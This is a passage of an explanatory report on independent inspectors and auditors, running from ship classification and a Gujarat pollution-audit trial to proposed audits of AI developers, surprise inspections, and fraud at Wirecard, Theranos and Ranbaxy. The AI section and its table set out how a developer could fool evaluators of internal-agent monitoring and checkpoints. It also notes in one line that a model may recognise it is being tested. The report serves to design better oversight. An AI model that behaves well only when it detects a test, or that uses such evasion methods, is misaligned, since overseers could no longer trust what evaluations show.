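A French criminal court convicted RINA in 2008 of causing pollution through negligence, fined it €375,000 and made it share liability with the other defendants for about €200 million in damages. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. Spain sued ABS in New York for around $1 billion, but a federal appeals court ruled against Spain in 2012 because it had not produced enough evidence that ABS was reckless, which is much harder to prove than negligence.

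A classification society that might have to pay for a spill has good reason to inspect an old tanker carefully. The New York case suggests that this incentive depends heavily on where the victims sue.

The EU has tried to make societies stricter by supervising them directly. Under Regulation 391/2009, the European Commission assesses each society it recognises at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5% of the turnover from the work the regulation covers, or withdraw its recognition. Shipowners may not control a society, and a society may not depend heavily on one company for its income. The regulation also covers ships that change societies, as the *Erika* had done the year before it sank. The old society must hand over the ship's full history, and the new one may not certify the ship until the owner has dealt with any overdue repairs.

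### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally, the factories chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of research, the test was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

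The researchers took 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them under the new system. The other 240 went on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
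- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, presumably because they had the most to lose from an honest report.

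Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the new system but kept understating pollution at the others. The change therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the new terms mattered most. If it was the repeated measurements, companies could safely keep choosing their own auditors as long as somebody checked the auditors' work, but if it was random assignment, checking alone would achieve little. Or the old fees may have been too low to pay for real measurements, in which case a minimum fee might have helped. The researchers added the bonus for every auditor in the new system, so they can't cleanly separate its effect from what auditors and plants had learned in the first year. Two years is also too short to show whether plants would eventually have found ways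 to win over auditors they hadn't chosen.

Even so, the results were strong enough for Gujarat's pollution regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015.

### The case for private inspectors

Private inspectors can do work that many governments can't. The Bahamas could hardly keep marine engineers in every port its ships visit, but a large classification society already has surveyors there. A society that examines thousands of ships also sees how a particular design ages, which a small national agency might never learn.

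The other defence is reputation. An inspector with many clients risks losing all of them if it becomes known for passing one bad product, so it should be willing to lose a client over an honest report. Arthur Andersen, as a firm, had strong reason to be strict when it audited Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, and the scandal over Enron's accounts destroyed the whole firm. But the partners in Houston who handled the account depended on Enron for much of their own standing and income.

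For reputation to keep inspectors honest, someone must also notice bad inspections and care about them. Insurers lose money when a badly surveyed ship sinks, and European port authorities publish how the ships surveyed by each classification society perform in port inspections. In Gujarat, the auditors' only customers were the plants they audited, whose owners wanted to pass, so a reputation for leniency probably helped an auditor find work.

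Other regimes have tried to weaken the link between the inspector's income and the company's approval.

| Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | The company | Notified bodies, classification societies | A strict inspector may lose the client |
| Independent directors | The company | Auditors of American listed companies, since 2002 | The directors also want a clean report |
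| A regulator or a lottery | A common pool | The Gujarat experiment | An inspector chosen at random may lack the right skills |
| A public agency, which sends its own staff | A levy on the industry | The OCC's bank examiners | Banks can switch to another regulator and take their fees with them |

### The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the findings. The two-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

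In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some auditors could therefore start work before their client has decided what its controls should achieve.

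Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by bringing in specialists for six months and letting them examine anything. It could also keep the promise by hiring a consulting firm that helped design its controls, and asking the firm to spend two weeks confirming that those controls exist on paper.

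Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and so has an interest in rules that favour established auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, similarly argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The Gujarat experiment gives this worry some independent support, since auditors there competed for business from plants that gained nothing from accurate audits.

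Desai also notes that no single profession has all the necessary skills. Model testers understand how models behave, while accountants and security auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Some organisations are starting to combine these skills. The American accountants' institute and the start-up AIUC now offer a standard examination of a company's data controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, which they repeat every quarter.

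### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as a chance to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

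The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, adds some protection. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Its report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff.

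These rules deal with the crudest forms of pressure. A developer can still decline to rehire its auditor the next year, and the audit provision doesn't require it to explain why. The bill's definitions also don't cover "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a large business partnership might not. Accenture, for example, is working with Anthropic on embedded evaluation and also helps its own clients use Anthropic's models.

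The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder for the auditor to support its conclusions later. The developer also redacts the report and publishes it with a summary of the findings. Raji and colleagues warn that a company that controls publication can manipulate even a hired consultant's work, and they cite the reporting of an audit of HireVue's hiring software as an example.

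The audit mainly checks whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which AI evaluators don't yet have.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so the details of the Illinois law may matter well beyond the state.

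### Evaluators' ties to the companies

People may still doubt an evaluator's independence even if it refuses developers' money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

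People in the field answer that it has always been small, and that developers' former staff are well suited to judging what models can do. Both points are fair, and accountants have rules for a similar problem. The SEC bars anyone whose spouse is on a client's board from that client's audit team. Someone who leaves a company to join its auditor may not help audit the period when they worked there. Similar rules for AI would keep the investigator off any new investigation of OpenAI while Christiano is on the board, and the former Anthropic employee off reviews of their own time at the company. Both could still evaluate other developers.

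Critics have also attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This complaint is about beliefs, and it partly conflicts with the other one, since a person who fears AI may be harder on the developers than a neutral observer would be. Accounting rules don't help much with this problem. Having a second evaluator with a different outlook repeat the most disputed tests would be more useful.

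The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for their clients and may want more business from the developers. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would mean competitors judging one another.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could take away an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

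The Gujarat system is one such way. Illinois can already charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315. Its legislature could extend those fees to pay for the audits and have the overseer appoint each auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years. A developer could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but couldn't dismiss one for being strict.

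Assigning auditors purely at random would make less sense for AI than for smoke emissions. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI, and some of them specialise, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to assess a developer's computer security. The overseer would probably have to choose by skill and use a lottery only where several evaluators are equally suitable.

Repeating tests would be easier to copy. If an evaluator softened the results of five tests and the overseer repeated a random fifth of all the evaluator's tests, the overseer would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the five. The developer would need to keep the exact version of the model, along with its tools and settings, because a newer version could give different results even if the evaluator had reported honestly. Judgments about a company's culture or management are much harder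 to repeat.

The six companies could try this without a new law. The accord commits them to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to create a common fund and ask an outside body to choose their auditors.

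## Are surprise inspections better than announced ones?

TÜV Rheinland inspected the French implant factory only by appointment, and EU law now requires notified bodies to make some visits without warning. Studies disagree, though, about how much surprise inspections achieve, partly because surprise has several separate effects. Inspectors may see what a company would otherwise have hidden, and the company may behave better on days when nobody visits. But inspectors also lose time and cooperation, because a company that isn't expecting them may not have the right people or records ready.

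### What a company can do with notice

Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a day by skipping a safety test. An inspector visits one day a year and always notices if the factory skips the test that day. If the managers know the date, they can run the test for the visit and skip it for the rest of the year, and even an enormous fine won't change that. If the inspector picks the day at random and tells nobody, each day of skipping carries a 1 in 365 chance of a fine, so skipping is unprofitable if the fine exceeds $365,000. If the fine is smaller, the factory still saves money by skipping the test every day and paying the fine once a year.

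Advance notice does less harm when a company can't easily undo an improvement. If a company replaces a leaking roof before an inspection, the inspector never sees the leak, but the public still benefits because the roof stays fixed. Notice is more of a problem for things a company can switch on and off, such as a smoke filter that costs money to run.

### The FDA's double standard

For many years the FDA inspected American drug factories almost always without warning but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). By March 2021, 73% of the establishments making active ingredients for the American market were overseas. FDA investigators told the GAO that giving notice made it harder to see how a plant normally ran. Investigators also had to rely in many cases on translators the plant provided.

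Neither the main American drug law nor the FDA's regulations required this notice, according to *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FDA gave notice for practical reasons, and FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions economic zones where inspectors need an escort and unreliable transport in remote areas.

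Between January 2014 and August 2015, the FDA gave Indian plants one business day's notice or less. Chemjobber (2019), a blog about the chemical industry, quotes the journalist Katherine Eban on one of the first visits. Two investigators feared that managers at a plant in northern India had found out about a surprise inspection planned for Monday, so they arrived on Sunday. They expected a quiet laboratory but found staff backdating documents.

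Eban reports that serious findings became much more common under the programme. There was no comparison group, so the increase could partly reflect which plants the FDA chose to visit. The GAO reports that the agency ended the programme partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating it. Until June 2020, the FDA's inspection database had no field for recording whether a visit was unannounced.

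The FDA began a better-designed pilot in March 2022. According to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), the agency plans about 250 visits to Indian and Chinese plants with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, and will compare their findings and costs. By May 2024, it had started 110 of the short-notice visits and 32 of the others, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

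The pilot has already shown some drawbacks of surprise inspections. One plant had gone out of business when the investigators arrived, and staff at another said it wasn't ready for an inspection. The investigators twice found another country's inspectors already there. The FDA considered these problems manageable. Staffing is a harder problem because the FDA sends two investigators on each surprise visit for safety, whereas most earlier inspections needed only one. The agency carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it was short of investigators.

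If surprise inspections take twice the staff, the FDA may have to visit each plant less often, which could also be harmful. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes a study of FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022 in which plants complied less well the longer they had gone without a visit. A surprise inspection therefore has to find considerably more problems than an announced one to be worth the extra investigator.

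In May 2025, without waiting for the results of its pilot, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign makers of food, medicines and other medical products. It also said it would clarify its rules on refusing hotels and transport from the companies it inspects. To support the change, it noted that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had time to prepare. That is a good reason to inspect foreign plants, but it doesn't show whether unannounced visits find more than announced ones, since foreign plants may simply be worse.

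There is little evidence so far on the expansion itself. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a news summary, reports that Indian plants' inspection results have improved over the past decade relative to plants elsewhere. Most of that decade came before the expansion, and a general trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from surprise inspections and how much from better factories.

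### Surprise in Danish and American hospitals

The most direct test is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors, and the researchers let them assume that the inspection would take place over the two days before the meeting. At the surprise hospitals, the inspectors came about three months early. Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators of quality and safety and made more than 16,000 usable assessments.

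Hospitals given surprise inspections fell short on 4.0% of the checks and those given announced inspections on 3.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise of five percentage points, and the result makes an effect that large unlikely. The result is still compatible with a rise from 3.5% to about 6%, which would mean finding many more problems.

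The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. Managers who knew the date may not have prepared, so the trial may have compared two groups of hospitals that were both behaving normally. The inspectors did report that surprise visits were no more inconvenient than announced ones and that staff reacted well to them.

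American hospitals have more at stake, because losing accreditation can hurt them badly. The Joint Commission, an accrediting body, inspects them without warning, usually for about a week. According to AcademyHealth, hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness". *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

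Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of those admitted at other times. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In large teaching hospitals the gap was 0.38 points. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates showed a larger fall in deaths than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

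Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections and several other measures of safety did not change detectably, and the confidence interval for the overall result only just excludes zero. But if the effect is real, staff seem to have taken more care while the inspectors were there. The inspectors would then have seen better care than usual even though the visit was unannounced, and the constant possibility of a visit would not have been enough to keep standards that high all year.

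### Polluting on the days off

American air pollution monitoring is a clearer case of people exploiting a schedule. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure soot and dust only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

Pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. In counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, the gap was more than 7%. Sites that measured pollution every day showed no gap, and the gap disappeared where a one-day-in-six monitor had closed. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The gap was also larger in places with many wood-product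 factories, which often run below full capacity and so can probably choose when to cut back.

A random schedule would have made it much harder to time pollution around the monitoring days. So would measuring every day, which would cost about $41,000 a site each year instead of $21,000, according to a 1993 estimate that Zou cites. For a county near the limit, the extra $20,000 is a small price for removing any reason to plan around the schedule.

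### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

Choosing companies at random is different from inspecting them by surprise. A regulator can pick a factory by lottery and give it a month's notice, or pick it because of a complaint and arrive unannounced. Two large studies tested random selection and found opposite results.

California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, normally without warning. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. These results show that an inspection can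 improve a company's conduct after the inspector has gone. But because the study compared inspection with no inspection, it can't show how much of the benefit came from surprise.

The economists who tested randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat also worked with the pollution regulator on its own inspections. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, 481 of the 960 plants in the sample got extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled their inspections, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the plants complied only slightly better.

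The extra inspectors went to plants at random, and most of those plants were not extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The regulator also had poor information about which plants were dirty and could have chosen better with better measurements.

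### Why the results differ

Surprise helps most when an organization can hide a problem quickly. A city can discourage driving for a day, and a laboratory can backdate a form in minutes. At Hetero, an Indian drugmaker, security cameras recorded people shredding documents in the middle of the night, hours before an FDA inspection, according to RAPS's *A Peek Behind the Curtain*. A hospital department that has never trained its staff in a procedure would need much longer to hide that, so inspectors looking for this kind of problem lose little by giving notice.

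Inspectors also have to know where to look. Gujarat's random visits were often wasted on plants with no serious violation. It is probably best to choose targets based on evidence and keep the timing secret. A few random visits are still worthwhile, because inspectors who visit only suspected offenders never learn whether they have overlooked others.

Finally, surprise helps only if a finding has consequences. Higher penalties make it more valuable because they give companies more reason to hide problems before an announced inspection. Danish hospitals risked nothing in the trial, so a warning gave them little reason to prepare. Counties near the legal pollution limit risked costly restrictions on their factories, and they had the largest gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

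### Surprise at an AI developer

A developer usually decides when to invite evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it may be more willing to do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule, such as a review every three months, removes that choice but lets the developer prepare its documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues also consider random spot checks, where the developer knows a review could come within an agreed period but not on which day.

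A spot check doesn't have to involve a visit. An evaluator could ask at 10 a.m. for all of the previous day's alerts from the system that monitors internal agents, with a noon deadline. It could also choose a checkpoint at random from the dozens that a developer saves during training, or arrive at the office and ask to see an agent's current permissions. These requests test different things, and a developer could prepare for some much faster than for others.

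| What the evaluator wants to see | What a dishonest developer could do within a day | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal agents | Extend it to activity it normally misses, or put more staff on the alerts | A dated history of the settings, and staff rotas |
| Agents' permissions | Withdraw the risky ones until the evaluator leaves | A log of every change |
| A saved checkpoint | Delete it, or briefly retrain a copy and present that as the original | A digital fingerprint that the developer gave to an outsider when it saved the checkpoint |
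| Staff messages and incident reports | Delete them, or move the discussion elsewhere | Backups and a record of deletions |
| Computing power used in a past training run | Very little, if an outside company supplied the computers | The supplier's own records |

With the records in the last column, evaluators would have much less need to arrive unannounced. They could give a month's notice of a visit and name the past dates they wanted to examine only after they arrived. Suppose a developer switches off part of its monitoring on 30 days of the year to save computing power. If evaluators always look at the first day of the month, the developer can avoid those 12 days and never be caught. If they choose 12 past days at random, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 30. The developer can't change what it did on a past day, so it would have to alter the record to hide the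 gap.

The records therefore have to be hard to alter. FDAnews' *OMQ's End-of-Year Review Finds Many Issues With Overseas cGMP Practices* describes a Chinese drugmaker that had deleted test results from its computers and disabled the audit trail, the automatic log of who changed what. Continuous measurement alone doesn't solve this, because someone can turn the instrument off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence of strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. An AI developer could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs every night without disclosing their contents. Evaluators could treat a missing fingerprint as a finding in itself.

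Surprise remains useful for testing how people respond to an emergency. An evaluator might have a test agent attempt something forbidden but harmless at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long staff take to stop it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could label evaluators' activity so that false alarms don't disrupt real work. But if the people handling alerts can see the label, the exercise only measures how they respond when they know it is a test. Instead, two or three senior employees could be told about the exercise and stop it if it caused trouble. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even when the staff do not.

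Unannounced visits would burden developers, who, Charnock and colleagues note, would have to vet evaluators, prepare computers for them, find staff to supervise them and perhaps pause a large training run. They expect developers to be less willing to agree to such visits voluntarily, and think surprise adds little where a developer couldn't manipulate the evidence anyway. Developers could do much of the vetting and computer setup in advance, just as states approve nuclear inspectors long before the IAEA gives two hours' notice of a visit to a building. Pausing a training run is harder to plan for, but evaluators could read most of the relevant records while it continued.

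Evaluators who already work inside a company can surprise it more easily. With their own login, they can open last night's alerts without asking anyone, though the company won't be surprised if it is monitoring their searches. They could also observe ordinary meetings, although Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive conversations out of sight. The evidence from American hospitals suggests that people may behave better in front of a visitor for a week, but nobody has measured whether they can keep it up for a year.

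Evaluators would need some way to attach consequences to the results. An evaluator can't fine a developer that takes three days to produce logs due by noon, but it could publish how many surprise requests it made each quarter and how many the developer met on time. Those figures would reveal no trade secrets, so the developer would find it hard to justify redacting them.

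## How have companies hidden problems from inspectors who had access?

A surprise inspection doesn't help if the company shows the inspector the wrong machines or a false letter. Wirecard, Theranos, Ranbaxy and Volkswagen all spent years misleading inspectors who had considerable rights. In each case, someone other than the official inspector raised the alarm.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

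Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants. It said it also referred merchants to partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, which processed the payments and owed Wirecard a share of the fees. Wirecard reported that these partners supplied most of the group's operating profit from 2016 to 2018. Little of the money reached Wirecard's own accounts, supposedly because the partners paid it into escrow accounts run by a trustee, as security against losses such as refunds.

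German law entitled Wirecard's auditor, EY, to any document or explanation it needed from the company, but gave it no power over a trustee or a bank in Singapore. Auditors normally get around this by having the client authorise its bank to answer them directly. According to the Financial Times, EY went more than three years without asking the Singapore bank about the money, and relied instead on papers from the trustee and Wirecard.

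Martin Wambach investigated EY's audits of Wirecard for the German parliament. He found that EY seemed to have checked the partner revenue only through letters from the partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Bloomberg Tax's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021) reports that he considered EY's evidence unreliable because it came from Wirecard instead of neutral parties such as banks.

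KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows why the trustee's letters always agreed with Wirecard's books. Each letter stated only a total, and Wirecard's bookkeepers entered that total in the books instead of tracking individual payments into the escrow accounts. Comparing the letters with the books therefore gave auditors no independent check on the balance.

The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In October 2019 it published internal documents that listed 34 important customers of one of Wirecard's partners. When its reporters contacted them, 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Another eight had shut down before the period in which the documents showed them making payments. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for large groups of merchants. Its supervisory board hired KPMG, another big accounting firm, to investigate.

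KPMG tried to trace the payments back to their source. Some documents arrived months late and others never came. Almost all the documents it received were electronic copies that it couldn't authenticate. Wirecard said its management board kept no minutes. The trustee had quit in late 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's questions. KPMG could verify €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. But KPMG had only the trustee's letters, and no bank statements, for about €1 billion of supposed payments into escrow.

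In March 2020 KPMG's staff visited the banks where a new trustee was supposed to be holding the money. An employee at one branch told them the money belonged to Wirecard. KPMG still wanted written confirmation from the department that handled such enquiries, but did not get it before the report was due; the stated reason was the pandemic. The bank statements KPMG had seen named the trustee and didn't mention Wirecard.

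Wirecard also gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. The totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG's unfinished analysis had found no significant reason to doubt the records. But this match is weak evidence if the same people could have produced both the records and the statements. KPMG planned to contact a sample of the merchants, which would have been a better test.

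KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether Wirecard's partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard (2020) told investors that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the revenue as verified to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had stated its limits clearly, but its report ran to dozens of pages and Wirecard summarised it first. A one-line disclaimer at the top of the report would have been harder to present as a favourable finding.

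In June 2020 two Philippine banks said that documents showing they held Wirecard's money were false, and EY refused to approve the latest accounts. On 22 June Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, according to the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later. A Munich court has since declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void. According to BTW Media, the court didn't need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged or whether the partner business was entirely fictitious.

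Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that EY dropped its appeal largely because the regulator had not found criminal intent. Such a finding could have exposed the firm to unlimited damages, but without one its liability in a civil case would be capped at €4 million.

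Wider access to Wirecard's files would probably have given EY more documents of the same kind. EY needed to contact the bank directly, using contact details it had found itself. An audit contract could require the company to arrange this with any trustee who holds its cash, and the auditor could treat a trustee's failure to respond as a scope limitation.

### The room that Theranos left off the tour

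Theranos, a California start-up once valued at $9 billion, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Its laboratory used its own devices, called Edisons, alongside ordinary machines from companies such as Siemens. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, was responsible for inspecting the laboratory. Under federal law, inspectors may enter a laboratory with or without notice and see any equipment or records the agency considers relevant.

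During one CMS inspection, Theranos told employees in a section of its laboratory called Normandy not to enter or leave. The inspectors toured the section with the ordinary machines and never saw the Edisons, which were Theranos's own devices, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge (2015) describes. The Verge obtained the inspection documents and found no mention of Theranos's own devices. The inspectors had the right to enter Normandy but may not have known it existed.

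As a second check, regulators require laboratories to test samples whose contents the laboratories don't know, in the same way that they test patients' blood, and then compare the answers. Tyler Shultz, an employee, believed that Theranos was cheating by running these samples on the ordinary machines. He warned the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and got an insulting reply from her deputy. Dark Daily, a trade publication, reports that he also wrote to New York State's regulators under a false name, and that Theranos later threatened him with lawsuits.

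Theranos had been testing paying patients for almost two years when federal officials first inspected its devices in August 2015, according to The Verge's *Government says Theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*. Dark Daily reports that the FDA made this visit unannounced and that its inspectors spent 12 days at the Palo Alto site. In September, Erika Cheung, a former employee, wrote to CMS. Shultz and other former employees were sources for the Wall Street Journal article that made the problem public in October.

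CMS inspected the laboratory again that autumn, and this time it examined the Edisons' records. Fortune (2016) reports that in October 2014, 29% of the quality checks on the Edisons gave results outside Theranos's own acceptable range, and that the company kept using the devices. In January 2016, CMS told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", according to a second Fortune article (2016). Theranos later voided all the Edison results from 2014 and 2015.

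An inspector could have found the hidden room by picking recent patient results at random and asking to see the machine that produced each one. If, for example, the Edisons produced one in ten of the laboratory's results, a sample of 20 would have had an 88% chance of including at least one from an Edison. Theranos could still have lied about which machine it used, but it would have had to falsify records, which is riskier than hiding a room.

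### Ranbaxy's refrigerators

Ranbaxy, an Indian company, sold cheap copies of brand-name drugs in the United States. The FDA approves such drugs partly based on stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength. The factory stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six, nine and twelve months. FDA inspectors have a right to see the test records, but they can't watch the samples for a year, so the agency depends heavily on what the company writes down.

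In February 2006, FDA inspectors at a Ranbaxy factory in northern India found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators that the company had not told the agency about. FDA (2009), a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, reports that the company had counted 239 samples for American drug applications in the refrigerators. The company could only estimate how long each sample it checked had been there, from 2 to 201 days. Cold slows most of the chemical changes that spoil a drug, so a chilled tablet may pass a test that it would have failed after months at room temperature.

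Ranbaxy also gave the FDA false test dates. After the inspection, it sent corrected reports showing that staff had run some tests weeks or months later than claimed. In many cases, tests supposedly done months apart had taken place within a few days of each other. Ranbaxy then kept sending the old false dates in its yearly reports for two of the drugs. In 2008 inspectors found manufacturing records with the signatures or initials of employees who hadn't been at the factory that day. Ranbaxy also submitted results for samples that did not exist, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

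Ranbaxy's directors had known about false data since late 2004. After an executive, Dinesh Thakur, investigated the company's data, his boss told a committee of the board that Ranbaxy had deceived regulators about more than 200 products in more than 40 countries, Fortune (2013) reports. Thakur resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005, according to MPR News' *'Bottle of Lies' exposes the dark side of the generic-drug boom* (2019).

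Besides Thakur, consultants that Ranbaxy had hired to audit its factories also warned the company. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* recounts that they told it in 2003 and 2005 that it was breaking manufacturing rules. The consultants had enough access to find serious problems, but they worked for Ranbaxy and reported to it.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA. The fines, forfeiture and civil settlement totaled $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48.6 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. The plea came eight years after he first contacted the FDA, though the agency had blocked imports from two of the factories in 2008.

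A rule requiring auditors to send serious findings to the regulator as well as the client could have alerted the FDA in 2003. Inspectors also benefit from comparing test records with records that a company keeps for other reasons. For example, a manager who forges a signature may forget to change the attendance lists that the factory uses to pay its staff. Lawyers for women with PIP breast implants made a similar point about the company's silicone purchases.

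### The Volkswagens that recognised a test

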